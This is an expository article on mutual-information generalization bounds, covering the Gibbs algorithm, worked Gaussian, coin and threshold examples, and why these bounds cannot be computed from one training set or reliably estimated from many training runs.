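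Only D(P‖G_s) depends on P, and it is smallest when P = G_s. The Gibbs algorithm draws its output from G_s. At β = 100, if Q gives two hypotheses equal weight, the one with empirical risk lower by 0.01 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be the output.

For a loss between 0 and 1, we can bound I(S;W) without knowing µ. Replacing one training example changes L_s(w) by at most 1/n, so it changes each weight e^(−βL_s(w)) by a factor of at most e^(β/n), and Z_s by at most the same factor. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2β/n), which makes the algorithm differentially private. Replacing all n examples changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(2β), so I(S;W) ≤ 2β, and the bound on the generalization error is √(β/n). For β = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1.

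*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (2026) improves a bound on the mutual information of private algorithms by a constant factor. The generalization bound improves by less because it depends on the square root of the mutual information. Even if the limit of 2β fell by half, the generalization bound for β = 100 would only drop to 0.071.

The Gibbs algorithm has a much better bound of β/(2n), which Xu and Raginsky quote from an earlier paper. For β = 100 it is 0.005, a twentieth of the first value. An identity that Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved gives a short derivation. Let L(S;W) be the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the KL divergence with its two distributions in the opposite order. Then the average generalization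 error of the Gibbs algorithm is exactly

(I(S;W) + L(S;W))/β

This is because the sum of the two divergences is the average of ln P_{W|S} under the true joint distribution, minus its average when S and W are independent. For the Gibbs algorithm, ln P_{W|S} is ln Q(W) − βL_S(W) − ln Z_S. The first term depends only on W and the last only on S, so both cancel. What remains is the average population risk minus the average empirical risk, multiplied by β.

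The identity shows that I(S;W) is at most βg, where g is the average generalization error. For a loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 gives g ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n)) ≤ √(βg/(2n)), and squaring and dividing by g gives g ≤ β/(2n). If the lautum information is at least as large as the mutual information, as it is when the output is the data plus normal noise, the bound halves to β/(4n), or 0.0025. Unlike the exact error, β/(2n) can be computed from β and n without knowing µ.

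A small generalization error is not enough to make the output good. If w* is the best hypothesis in a countable class, Xu and Raginsky show that the average population risk of the Gibbs algorithm exceeds that of w* by at most

ln(1/Q(w*))/β + β/(2n)

With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and β = 100, this is 0.069 + 0.005 = 0.074. The best choice, β ≈ 372, lowers it to 0.037, still twice the 0.019 for empirical risk minimization. The Gibbs algorithm does better when Q reflects knowledge of which hypotheses are likely to be good. Suppose we list infinitely many hypotheses in order of preference and give the i-th a weight of 6/(π²i²). At β = 100, the excess is at most about 0.01 if the best hypothesis is first on the list, and 0.056 if it is tenth.

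When β reaches 2n, the bound β/(2n) is vacuous, although the algorithm may still generalize. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) covers this range, where the algorithm behaves almost like empirical risk minimization. Its bound applies with high probability to a single draw of W. The simplest version depends on the share of hypotheses under Q that fit the training data at least as well as W does, and not on β. If that share is one in a million, the gap is at most about 0.033 with 95% probability.

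### The mean of normal data

Now let each example be a number from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The algorithm estimates m by averaging the sample and adding normal noise of variance τ². Over all training sets, the variance of W is v/n + τ². Once we know S, only the noise is uncertain, so the variance is τ². For normal variables, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these two variances:

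I(S;W) = ½ · ln(1 + v/(nτ²))

With variance v = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the mutual information is 0.35 nats. With v = 100, it is 2.31 nats. The result depends on the variance and on the assumption that the data are normal, but not on the true mean. Once the noise is small enough, each further tenfold cut in its standard deviation adds about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Without noise, the information is infinite, because S determines the average, a real number, to every decimal place.

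With the squared loss (w − z)², the generalization error does not depend on the amount of noise. The average loss on new data is v + v/n + τ², the sum of the variances of the new example, the sample average and the noise. The average loss on the training data is v − v/n + τ², because the sample average lies closer to the examples it was computed from. The difference is 2v/n. For v = 1 that is 0.0002, whether the mutual information is 0.35 nats or infinite.

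Aminian and colleagues use their identity to calculate the error of a Gibbs algorithm on the same problem. If Q is normal with variance q, the error is 2v/(n(1 + 1/(2βq))), which is just below 2v/n for large β. The error depends on the data's distribution only through its variance, so here the data don't have to be normal.

### One example at a time

The individual-sample bound replaces I(S;W) with the information the output carries about each example separately. For the noiseless average, this is finite. The variance of W is v/n over all training sets, and (n − 1)v/n² once we know one example. Half the logarithm of the ratio is

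I(W;Z_i) = ½ · ln(n/(n−1))

With 10,000 examples, the mutual information between the average and any one example is about 0.00005 nats. These terms add up to about half a nat over all the examples, even though I(S;W) is infinite. The average alone gives almost no information about any one example, but someone who also knew all the others could calculate that example exactly.

The variance v cancels out of this formula, but it comes back through the loss. Theorem 1 needs one σ that works for every hypothesis, and for squared loss on normal data there is none. The loss has heavier tails than a normal variable, and its variance grows without limit as w moves away from m. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli avoid the problem by considering only an independent pair W̄ and Z̄, in which W̄ stays close to m. They also need only the lower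 tail of the loss, because this algorithm never has a negative average generalization error. The lower tail is light because a squared loss cannot fall below 0. It meets the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = √2 · v(n+1)/n, which gives the bound

v · ((n+1)/n) · √(2 · ln(n/(n−1)))

For v = 1, the bound compares with the true error as follows.

| Examples n | Individual-sample bound | True error 2v/n | Ratio |
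|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.143 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0002 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00141 | 0.000002 | 707 |

The bound falls like 1/√n and the error like 1/n, so the ratio grows like √(n/2).

In another example from the same paper, the individual-sample bound is much tighter. Each data point has two independent standard normal coordinates, a hypothesis is a direction in the plane, and the loss is minus the point's coordinate along that direction. Every direction has a population risk of 0, so any apparent success on the training set is overfitting. The algorithm picks the direction of the sample average, and its average generalization error is √(π/(2n)), or 0.0125 for n = 10,000. I(S;W) is again infinite, but for large n the information about one example is about π/(4n) nats. Since σ is 1, the individual-sample bound is about √(2π/(4n)), which equals the true error. The bound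 is also close to the error of an algorithm that reports this direction only 5% of the time and a random one otherwise, even though I(S;W) is still infinite.

The square-root bound falls at the right rate for the direction problem, where the true error falls like 1/√n, but too slowly for the mean, where the true error is 2v/n. *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) gets the faster rate by applying the sub-Gaussian assumption to the excess loss, which is the loss of w minus the loss of the best hypothesis, here (w − z)² − (m − z)². Subtracting the loss of a fixed hypothesis does not change the average generalization error, but it makes σ shrink as n grows. The sample average usually lies within about √(v/n) of m, where the excess loss has a standard deviation of about 2v/√n. As a rough check, using this value as σ gives √(2 · (4v²/n) · (1/(2n))) = 2v/n, which matches the true error.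 *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) adds a mutual-information lower bound on the error that falls at the same rate as the upper bound but has a different constant. The improvement requires more knowledge of µ, because σ now depends on how far the output tends to be from the true mean.

For coin flips, the bound is finite but still inaccurate. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* considers an algorithm that returns the share of heads in n flips, again with squared loss. The share has only n + 1 possible values, so I(S;W) is at most ln(n + 1). For n = 10,000, the bound is therefore at most 0.021 for any coin. Knowing the coin's probability of heads hardly lowers the bound, as these values for the same n show.

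| | Fair coin | 90% heads |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;W), in nats | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Bound from I(S;W) | 0.0163 | 0.0155 |
| Individual-sample bound | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| True error | 0.00005 | 0.000018 |

The true error falls by almost two-thirds from the fair coin to the 90% coin, but the information falls by only a tenth. The same paper derives new bounds by drawing the training set at random from a larger pool of examples and conditioning on the pool, and these are tighter than the individual-sample bound in two examples. The information in the coin example grows like ½ ln n, so the bound still goes to zero as n grows. Simeone and Romano report similar logarithmic growth for stochastic gradient descent with suitable step sizes.

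### Thresholds on N points

The infinite values so far came from outputs with unlimited decimal places. Information can also be large when every output is a whole number, as in learning a threshold. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the threshold k labels an input 1 if it is at least k and 0 otherwise. Some threshold labels all the data correctly. The VC dimension is 1, so this is an easy learning problem for any N.

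*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound for learners that make no errors on the training set (consistent) and always return a threshold (proper). For each such learner, randomized or not, there is a data distribution for which I(S;W) is at least of order (log log N)/n² bits. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) improves this bound to order log log N for any sample size of at least 2.

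The proof is easiest to follow for a deterministic learner. Consider training sets whose informative examples are an input i with label 0 and a larger input j with label 1. The learner must return a threshold above i and no higher than j. Write its answers in an N × N table, with a row for each i and a column for each j. Put i in each diagonal entry and fill the entries below the diagonal by symmetry. Some row or column must then contain at least log₂ N + 1 different answers, counting the diagonal. This follows by induction, doubling N at each step. Split the inputs into a lower and an upper half. The part of the table with both inputs in the lower half has a row with at least log₂ N different answers, all in the lower half. The part with both inputs in the upper half has a column with at least log₂ N different answers, all in the upper half. The answer where that row and column cross is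 in one half or the other, so it is new to either the row or the column, which then has at least log₂ N + 1 different answers.

We can choose µ so that one informative input is fixed and the other is equally likely to be any of those that produce different answers. The learner's output then identifies the second input, which takes about log log N bits. Bassily and colleagues lost the factor of n² because their argument relied on the informative examples arriving in particular positions, which is rare. Nachum and colleagues observed that shuffling the examples before learning never increases the information, so they could ignore the order.

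In practice, log log N is small. Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that picks at random among all consistent thresholds reveals at most about log log N + 1 bits about its training set. For N = 2⁶⁴ that is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats, which gives a bound of 0.016 for every µ. But the lower bound grows without limit as N grows. If the inputs can be any real number, no consistent and proper learner has a finite upper bound on I(S;W) that holds for every µ.

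VC dimension does not explain the difficulty. Point functions, which label one input 1 and all others 0, also have VC dimension 1, but a learner that picks at random among those consistent with the training set reveals at most 2 bits about it whenever N is at least 2n. This learner is not differentially private in the strict sense used for the Gibbs algorithm, and a proper learner that is would need more and more examples as N grows.

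A learner can avoid the lower bound by violating one of its conditions, but it may then fail to learn. For example, a learner that labels the training inputs correctly and every other input by a fair coin flip is consistent but not proper. It reveals at most n bits, however large N is, but its predictions outside the training set are no better than chance. The Gibbs algorithm is proper but not consistent, and it reveals at most 2β nats. However, if all N thresholds have equal weight, β must grow with ln N for the guarantee above to ensure a good threshold.

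*Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity* (2022) shows that some learner can learn a class with finite mutual information exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must predict labels one at a time. For thresholds on N points, it is about log₂ N, because the adversary can keep halving the remaining range. For thresholds on the real line, it is infinite. The paper's general learner may reveal about 2^d bits for a class of Littlestone dimension d, and how much of this is necessary remains open.

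Another solution is to condition the information on part of the data. Xu and Raginsky analyze a learner that splits the data into two halves of 5,000. It uses the first half to make a list of at most 5,001 thresholds, one for each way of labelling those inputs, and picks the one with the lowest empirical risk on the second half. Given the first half, the output carries at most ln 5,001 ≈ 8.5 nats of information about the second. The average gap between the population risk and the risk on the second half is therefore at most 0.029, for any N and any µ.

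A learner that knows the distribution of the inputs, but not the correct threshold, can be consistent and proper and still reveal little. Bassily and colleagues construct one that prepares a short list of thresholds in advance, so that every threshold disagrees with a listed one on at most a fraction 1/(n + 1) of inputs. If no threshold on the list fits the data, the learner moves to a finer list. The construction works for any class of VC dimension d, and the learner's output reveals on the order of d · log(n + 1) bits, regardless of N. So each input distribution has a consistent and proper learner that reveals little, but no single such learner does so for every distribution.

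## Why can the bound not be computed from one training set?

After training a model, a practitioner has one training set S, one output W, and usually the training code, which they can run on S again with a different random seed. They know n, and if the loss lies between 0 and 1, they can use σ = 1/2. The only unknown in the bound √(I(S;W)/(2n)) is then I(S;W), the average over training sets of D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W).

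### The missing marginal

The first distribution in that divergence, P_{W|S}, can be sampled using only S, because each rerun of the training code on S gives another draw. P_W is the distribution of outputs across all the training sets that µ could have produced, so each draw from it requires a new training set rather than another run on S.

Dropping the average over training sets does not solve the problem, because the term for the observed S still contains P_W. If the algorithm is deterministic, that term is ln(1/P_W(W)), which depends on how often the algorithm would return the same W from other training sets. Rerunning the algorithm on S always returns W, so it cannot be used to estimate that frequency.

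When the algorithm is random, the practitioner knows P_{W|S} exactly but not P_W. In the noisy average of normal data, P_{W|S} is centred on the sample average and P_W on the true mean m. With v = 1, τ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the term for the S at hand is 0.10 nats if the sample average equals m, 0.35 nats if it is one standard deviation away, and 1.10 nats if it is two away. To calculate the term, the practitioner would have to know how far their sample average is from m, and they wanted a bound because they don't know this.

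### A learner that returns its first example

A simple learner shows the difficulty. Each example is a single value, a hypothesis w is a guess that the next value will be w, and the loss is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. The learner takes n = 100 examples and returns the first, so W = Z_1. Suppose the data distribution µ is uniform on K values chosen at random between 0 and 1.

The output is a copy of Z_1, so I(S;W) is the entropy of one example, ln K. The term for each training set is also ln K. A new example differs from W with probability 1 − 1/K, and so does each of the other 99 training examples, but the loss on Z_1 is 0. The average generalization error is therefore (1 − 1/K)/100, which hardly depends on K.

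| Data distribution µ | I(S;W), in nats | Bound | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (K = 2) | 0.69 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| Uniform on K = 10⁹ values | 20.7 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Uniform on K = 10¹² values | 27.6 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Continuous | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |

In each of the last three rows, the practitioner sees 100 different numbers between 0 and 1. A hundred draws contain 4,950 pairs, so the chance of any repeated value is about 4,950/K, or 5 in a million for K = 10⁹. The absence of repeats is evidence against a small K, since it would happen less than 5% of the time for K below about 1,700. The sample is therefore compatible with any value of the bound from 0.19 to infinity.

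The sharper versions of the bound can't be computed from one training set either. The individual-sample bound is ten times smaller, at 0.032 and 0.037 for the two finite cases, but it is still infinite for continuous data. Russo and Zou's version uses only the information in the empirical risks, which determine which values occurred but not which came first. This subtracts about ln 100 nats from the information and lowers the bound from 0.32 to 0.28, but the bound still depends on K.

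The difficulty comes from mutual information, because this learner is easy to analyze without it. W depends only on Z_1, so the other 99 examples can serve as fresh data. The average gap is at most 0.01 for every µ, and by Hoeffding's inequality the average loss on those 99 examples is within 0.14 of the population risk with 95% confidence. A learner whose output is determined by a few of its training examples is a sample compression scheme, and Bassily and colleagues observe that even a scheme of constant size can reveal an unlimited amount of information.

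### No valid upper limit

The practitioner might instead accept a number U, calculated from S, that is at least I(S;W) with 95% confidence whatever µ is. For the first-example learner, U would have to be infinite nearly always, even when I(S;W) is tiny.

Let µ be any distribution, such as a fair coin, and let µ′ draw from µ with probability 0.9999 and from a continuous distribution otherwise. Under µ′ the distribution of the first example has a continuous component, so I(S;W) is infinite, and a valid U must be infinite for at least 95% of training sets. But about 99% of the training sets from µ′ (0.9999¹⁰⁰) contain no draw from the continuous distribution, and these sets are distributed exactly as they would be under µ. So U must also be infinite for at least 94.9% of the training sets from µ, although the true value for the fair coin is 0.69 nats. Reruns, resampling and more sophisticated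 statistics do not affect the argument, because they all start from the same S.

The argument also applies to the noisy average, even though its output is never an exact copy of anything. If one example in a million comes from a very wide distribution, 99% of training sets of 10,000 contain no such example. In the other 1%, the average can fall anywhere in a huge range, and widening that range increases I(S;W) without limit.

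Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, prove a general result of this type for differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. The result applies to any family of distributions that contains all mixtures of its members and within which differential entropy is unbounded. For any estimator, sample size and margin of error, such a family contains a distribution for which the estimator almost always misses by more than the margin.

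The example for mutual information is a pair X and Y in which Y is usually independent of X but, with small probability ε, equals −X to within e⁻ᵃ. The mutual information is at least aε, which grows without limit as a increases. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and a = 10⁶ it is at least 100 nats, but about 99% of samples of 100 pairs contain no pair in which Y was set close to −X, so the dependence cannot be seen in them. In learning, each pair would be a training set and the algorithm's output, so even 100 training runs on fresh data would not be enough to estimate the mutual information.

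Lower confidence limits on the mutual information exist, but they stay small. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that certifying an entropy takes a number of samples exponential in that entropy.

### What escapes the argument

The argument works only if µ can change in ways that the sample does not reveal, so it can fail if we make an assumption about µ. If we know that the data are normal, we can estimate I(S;W) for the noisy average from one training set, because it depends on µ only through the variance v. Ten thousand examples determine v to within a few percent. When v = 1 and τ = 0.01, the information is 0.347 nats, and a 95% upper limit would be about 0.353.

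A weaker assumption is that the data lie in a known bounded region and that their density changes no faster than a known rate L. Pichler and colleagues show that a histogram can then estimate differential entropy with a proven margin of error, and that neither condition is enough alone. For one-dimensional data with L = 10, 10,000 draws and 300 bins, the margin is 0.37 nats at 95% confidence. They describe this as a proof of concept. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and for I(S;W) a whole training set counts as one draw. They also stress that any such assumption comes from outside the sample.

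Records stored on a computer always have finite precision. If each record occupies 1,000 bytes, the first-example learner's output contains at most 5,545 nats of information about the training set. A rare component of weight 10⁻⁴ then adds less than 0.6 nats, so a finite upper limit is possible for coin flips. Finite precision helps little when the records are all different, as most real records are. A sample of 100 different records is compatible with µ being uniform over every possible record, so the upper limit U has to be about 5,545 nats, and the bound is 5.3.

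The other option is to use an algorithm that limits I(S;W) for every µ. Xu and Raginsky compare the algorithm to a communication channel from S to W, and this limit to the channel's capacity. The Gibbs algorithm has such a limit, 2β nats, and rounding the output also provides one. If W consists of d weights and has length at most B, Xu and Raginsky round it to a grid of spacing about 1/√n, which leaves at most (2B√(dn))^d possible outputs. With 100 weights, B = 10 and n = 10,000, the rounded output shares at most 990 nats of information with S, and the bound is 0.22.

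They also analyze an algorithm that adds random noise to the empirical risk of each hypothesis and returns the one with the lowest total. The hypotheses form an infinite list in order of preference, and the noise for the i-th is exponentially distributed with mean i^1.1/n^(1/3). Hypotheses far down the list get so much noise that their empirical risks hardly influence the choice. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000, the mutual information between the training set and the output is at most 228 nats for any data distribution µ, so the expected generalization error is at most 0.11. If the first hypothesis on the list has the lowest population risk, the algorithm's average population risk is within 0.19 of that minimum.

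### The circularity

Someone who knew µ could evaluate I(S;W), but they could also calculate the population risk of W directly and subtract the empirical risk. That gives the generalization error of the model they have, without a bound.

The same is true of a practitioner who can draw more data from µ. For the first-example learner with K = 10⁹, the draws give almost no evidence about K until a value repeats, which happens on average after about 40,000 draws. The practitioner could then begin to estimate that ln K is about 21 and the bound about 0.32. But those 40,000 fresh examples would be enough to measure the population risk of W to within 0.007, with 95% confidence. With K = 10¹², the first repeat comes on average after about 1.25 million draws, enough to measure the risk to within 0.0012.

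A separate test set has its own drawbacks. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) point out that it usually comes out of the labelled data, which leaves less for training, and that anyone who adjusts the algorithm after seeing the test results technically needs a new one. A bound computed from S alone would avoid both problems, but a bound that requires fresh data has the same problems and gives a looser answer than the test set does.

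The circularity matters less to a theorist, who can study the bound for each µ in some class before anyone collects data. A theorist can also use I(S;W) to design an algorithm, as Xu and Raginsky did with the Gibbs algorithm.

### From the average training set to the one at hand

Even the exact value of I(S;W) would limit only the average gap, and the practitioner's own training set might be one of the bad ones. Xu and Raginsky address this with their Theorem 3. If I(S;W) is at most ε nats, the gap between population and empirical risk exceeds α with probability at most β when the number of examples is

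n = (8σ²/α²) · (ε/β + ln(2/β))

Here β is the probability of failure, not the β of the Gibbs algorithm. When W is independent of S, n = (2σ²/α²) · ln(2/β) is enough. For a loss between 0 and 1, α = β = 0.05 and ε = 1 nat, the theorem requires about 19,000 examples, compared with about 740 in the independent case, even though one nat is very little information. With 50 nats, the basic theorem limits the average gap to 0.05 with 10,000 examples, but Theorem 3 requires about 800,000 to guarantee the same gap with 95% probability.

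The proof imagines 1/β = 20 laboratories, each with its own training set from µ and its own run of the algorithm. A monitor who knows µ looks at all 20 results, picks the one with the largest gap in either direction, and reports the output, the laboratory's number and the sign of the gap. The 20 outputs together reveal at most 20ε nats about the 20 training sets. The monitor chooses among 40 combinations of laboratory and sign, which adds at most ln 40 nats. The decoupling lemma, applied to the centred function as before, then limits the average of the largest gap to

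√((2σ²/n) · (20ε + ln 40))

Suppose that a single run had more than a 5% chance of a gap above α. Then at least one of the 20 runs would have such a gap with probability above 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and the largest gap would average more than α/2. For n as large as the theorem requires, that contradicts the limit. The term ε/β appears because 20 laboratories reveal 20 times as much information as one.

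A more direct but less efficient route is to apply Markov's inequality to the bound on the average size of the gap, the version with the extra ln 2. By this inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds α with probability at most its average divided by α. This route would take about 135,000 examples. Algorithms that reveal almost nothing about the training set need far fewer, because the first term is then small. If ε is at most β · ln(2/β), here 0.18 nats, Theorem 3 requires about 5,900.

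### Whether the 1/β can be avoided

Bassily and colleagues prove a similar theorem by four methods. For a learner that reveals at most d bits, the probability of a gap above α is less than (d + 1)/(2nα² − 1). The constant is better than in Theorem 3, but the number of examples still grows like 1/β. The following sample sizes are for 1 nat (1.44 bits) and α = 0.05.

| Probability of failure β | Xu and Raginsky | Bassily and colleagues | W independent of S |
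|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19,000 | 10,000 | 740 |
| 0.01 | 84,000 | 49,000 | 1,060 |
| 0.001 | 806,000 | 489,000 | 1,520 |

They also show that no bound based on mutual information alone can do much better, because of the rare but revealing outcomes that Smith warned about. In their example, inputs come from a very large set, are all equally likely, and all have the correct label 1. The algorithm has a list of about 2ⁿ/n subsets, each containing at most half of the inputs. If one of these subsets contains the entire training set, the algorithm returns a classifier that labels that subset 1 and everything else 0. This classifier makes no errors on the training set but has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on a new input. Otherwise, the algorithm returns a classifier that labels everything 1, which is always right.

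Any particular subset contains the whole training set with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The list is just long enough that the chance of finding a subset that does is between 1/n and 4/n. The output then reveals about n bits, but this happens so rarely that I(S;W) is at most about 4 bits. With n = 10,000 and a failure probability β of 1 in 10,000, a bound of the form √((I(S;W) + ln(1/β))/(2n)) would limit the gap to at most 0.024. The actual gap is at least 0.5 with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

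Hellström and Durisi get a logarithm in place of 1/β by using a different quantity. The information density is the logarithm of P_{W|S}(W)/P_W(W) for the training set and output that actually occurred, and its average is I(S;W). They bound the gap for a single draw by

√((2σ²/n) · (information density + ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof chooses the best value of the parameter λ after the draw, although the underlying inequality holds only for a λ fixed in advance. Averaging over λ instead makes the step valid, at the price of replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(√n/δ) and n with n − 1. That changes the numbers only slightly.

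The corrected bound separates the good draws from the bad ones in Bassily and colleagues' example. When the algorithm labels everything 1, the information density is close to 0 and the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.02. When it returns one of the other classifiers, the density is at least 6,900 nats and the bound is 0.59, above the true gap of about 0.5. But telling the two kinds of draw apart requires P_W, which depends on µ. If µ covered only the subset that the returned classifier labels 1, the algorithm would return that classifier nearly every time, the classifier would be right on all new data, and the information density would be close to 0.

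Using higher moments of D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W) removes the dependence on the particular draw. With the t-th moment, Hellström and Durisi's bound depends on δ through 1/δ^(1/t), which grows more slowly than 1/δ as δ shrinks, but the higher moments can be much larger than I(S;W). In the same example, with δ = 1/10,000 and the chance of a bad draw taken as 4 in 10,000, the bound is about 1.67 for t = 1 and 0.99 for t = 2, and it falls to 0.59 as t goes to infinity. Another of their bounds uses maximal leakage and also grows only like ln(1/δ). Maximal leakage depends on µ only through which training sets are possible, but even the set of possible training sets is unknown for the first-example learner, whose maximal leakage is ln K.

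For this learner, the bound for a single draw is only slightly larger than the bound on the average. The information density is ln K on every draw, so with K = 10⁹ and δ = 0.05 the bound rises from 0.32 to 0.36. Knowing K would remove both obstacles, but without K the better dependence on δ does not help in computing the bound.

### Blocks of training data

The individual-sample bound is often much tighter than the basic one, so it is natural to ask whether it has a version that holds with high probability. Frey and colleagues study a family of bounds that runs between the two. They divide the training set into blocks S_1, ..., S_J of m examples each, and for each block they consider P_{W|S_j}, the distribution of the output given that block, averaged over the contents of all the others. For any reference distribution Q that does not depend on the data, the average generalization error is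 at most

√((2σ²/n) · (average of D(P_{W|S_1} ‖ Q) + ... + average of D(P_{W|S_J} ‖ Q)))

With a single block of size n and Q = P_W, this is the basic bound. Their example is again the mean of normal data with variance 1 and no added noise, now with a squared loss cut off at 1. The basic bound is infinite, and so is every version that replaces P_W with another distribution. With smaller blocks and a suitable Q, each divergence averages m/(2(n − m)) nats, so the bound is 1/(2√(n − m)). For n = 10,000 this is 0.005 with blocks of one example and 0.007 with two blocks of 5,000. (The paper prints values smaller by a factor of √2, because it misstates the constant in Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to the difference between two probabilities.)

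In the basic bound, the practitioner has P_{W|S} and lacks only P_W. With smaller blocks, they also lack P_{W|S_j}, because it averages over the other blocks that µ might have produced. In the example, both P_{W|S_j} and the Q that Frey and colleagues choose depend on the true mean, which the algorithm is meant to estimate.

Their second theorem is that no general high-probability version of these bounds can both shrink quickly with n and grow only like ln(1/δ). In their construction, the algorithm usually returns a hypothesis with zero loss on every possible example. But if the first block falls in a certain rare set, it memorizes the examples in the remaining blocks and returns a hypothesis that is wrong everywhere else. With n = 10,000 and blocks of one example, this happens about once in 92,000 training sets, and the gap is then at least 0.96. The block bound on the average error is at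 most 0.035 and shrinks like 1/√n. A version that grows like ln(1/δ) and also covers the rare failures can shrink no faster than about 1/ln n. Going from 10,000 to a million examples would therefore reduce it by only a third.

Using the actual blocks, instead of averages over all possible ones, does not help. In a training set where the algorithm memorizes, the block divergences add up to only about 12 nats, because each block on its own gives little information about the output. For the same training set, D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W) is over 40,000 nats. Splitting the data therefore gives a tighter bound on average, but the block bound does not detect this failure, whereas a bound based on the whole training set does. When the measure of the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality still gives a version with 1/δ in place of the logarithm.

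### A defect or a source of precision?

Researchers disagree about how much the dependence on µ matters. Sefidgaran and Zaidi, who want bounds that can be computed from the available sample, consider it a practical defect. They describe PAC-Bayes bounds as the leading alternative, but acknowledge that these can also be hard to evaluate for large neural networks.

Xu and Raginsky see this dependence on µ as the source of the bound's precision, and build most of their paper on stability for a particular µ instead of the worst one. The first-example learner partly supports this view. Its worst-case information is infinite, so someone who knows nothing about µ gets no guarantee, while someone who knows that the data are coin flips gets a bound of 0.059. But depending on µ does not ensure that the bound follows the true error. As µ varies, the true error stays between 0.005 and 0.01 while the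 bound goes from 0.059 to infinity.

Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be tighter than distribution-free ones given partial statistical knowledge of the data, and may be impossible to compute without it. Full knowledge of µ is often unnecessary, because a limit on how fast the divergences grow with the block size is enough to guarantee a rate at which the error falls as n grows. That limit cannot be determined from the training set, so it has to come from prior knowledge of the data and the algorithm.

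## What does it cost to estimate the information by training many times?

A researcher who can draw unlimited data from µ could try to estimate I(S;W) by applying a standard mutual-information estimator to many pairs (S, W). Each pair requires a training run on a fresh training set. With n = 10,000, a modest sample of 100 pairs takes 100 training runs and a million examples from µ.

### What N training runs can certify

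In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, David McAllester and Karl Stratos prove a limit on the lower bounds that any method can compute from N pairs. Suppose a method computes a number from the pairs that is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the pairs. If N is at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

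| Training runs N | Examples from µ at n = 10,000 | Most that N runs can certify, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 23.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 32.6 |

Certifying 50 nats, the amount that gives a bound of 0.05 with 10,000 examples, would take about six billion runs.

The reason is easiest to see in their version for KL divergences. Suppose we know a distribution P exactly, have N draws from Q, and want a lower limit on D(P‖Q). For example, P could be P_{W|S} for one training set and Q could be P_W, with the N draws being outputs from fresh training sets. Let Q′ draw from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P otherwise. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N, and a valid lower limit can rarely exceed ln N on samples from Q′. But at least a quarter of the time, N draws from Q′ include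 none from P, and then they are distributed exactly like draws from Q. So the lower limit can rarely exceed ln N on samples from Q either. With 100 runs, it can rarely exceed 4.6 nats, even if the true divergence is 10,000.

Here the rare component lowers the information, whereas in the argument against upper limits it raised it.

### Estimates from below

A generalization bound also needs an upper limit on the information, not a lower one. The bound √(I(S;W)/(2n)) still holds if I(S;W) is replaced by a larger number, but a smaller number may give a result below the actual generalization error. At most, a lower limit could show that the bound is too large to be useful, but this would take far too many training runs. With n = 10,000, the bound is vacuous when the information exceeds 20,000 nats, and certifying that would take about e^9,997 runs.

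Many popular estimators compute a lower bound on the mutual information. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives such a bound for every function F, and MINE trains a neural network to find the F that gives the highest one. McAllester and Stratos tested MINE and several related methods on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables whose mutual information is 106 nats. They gave each method 3,000 batches of 128 pairs and used the true value to choose its settings. In learning, each pair would require a training run, for a total of 384,000 runs. MINE's estimate was 35 nats. The highest lower-bound estimate was 62 nats, from a method they found very unstable. Another method gave 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, the maximum it can give with batches of that size. With 10,000 training examples, the true 106 nats would give a generalization bound of 0.073, while MINE's estimate would give 0.042.

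Their own method fits one probability model to the first variable alone and another to the first variable given the second, then subtracts the second model's entropy from the first's. Its estimate was 104 nats. But both entropy estimates tend to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low and is not a guaranteed bound.

Newer estimators have not solved the problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of methods on data whose true mutual information was known. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between data points, variational methods train a network to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, and generative methods learn the whole distribution. Each family was best in some settings. One test used 50,000 images of handwritten digits, paired so that the brightness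 of one image carried 5 nats of information about the brightness of the other. The three methods that produced an answer were wrong by 0.9, 2.3 and 3.5 nats.

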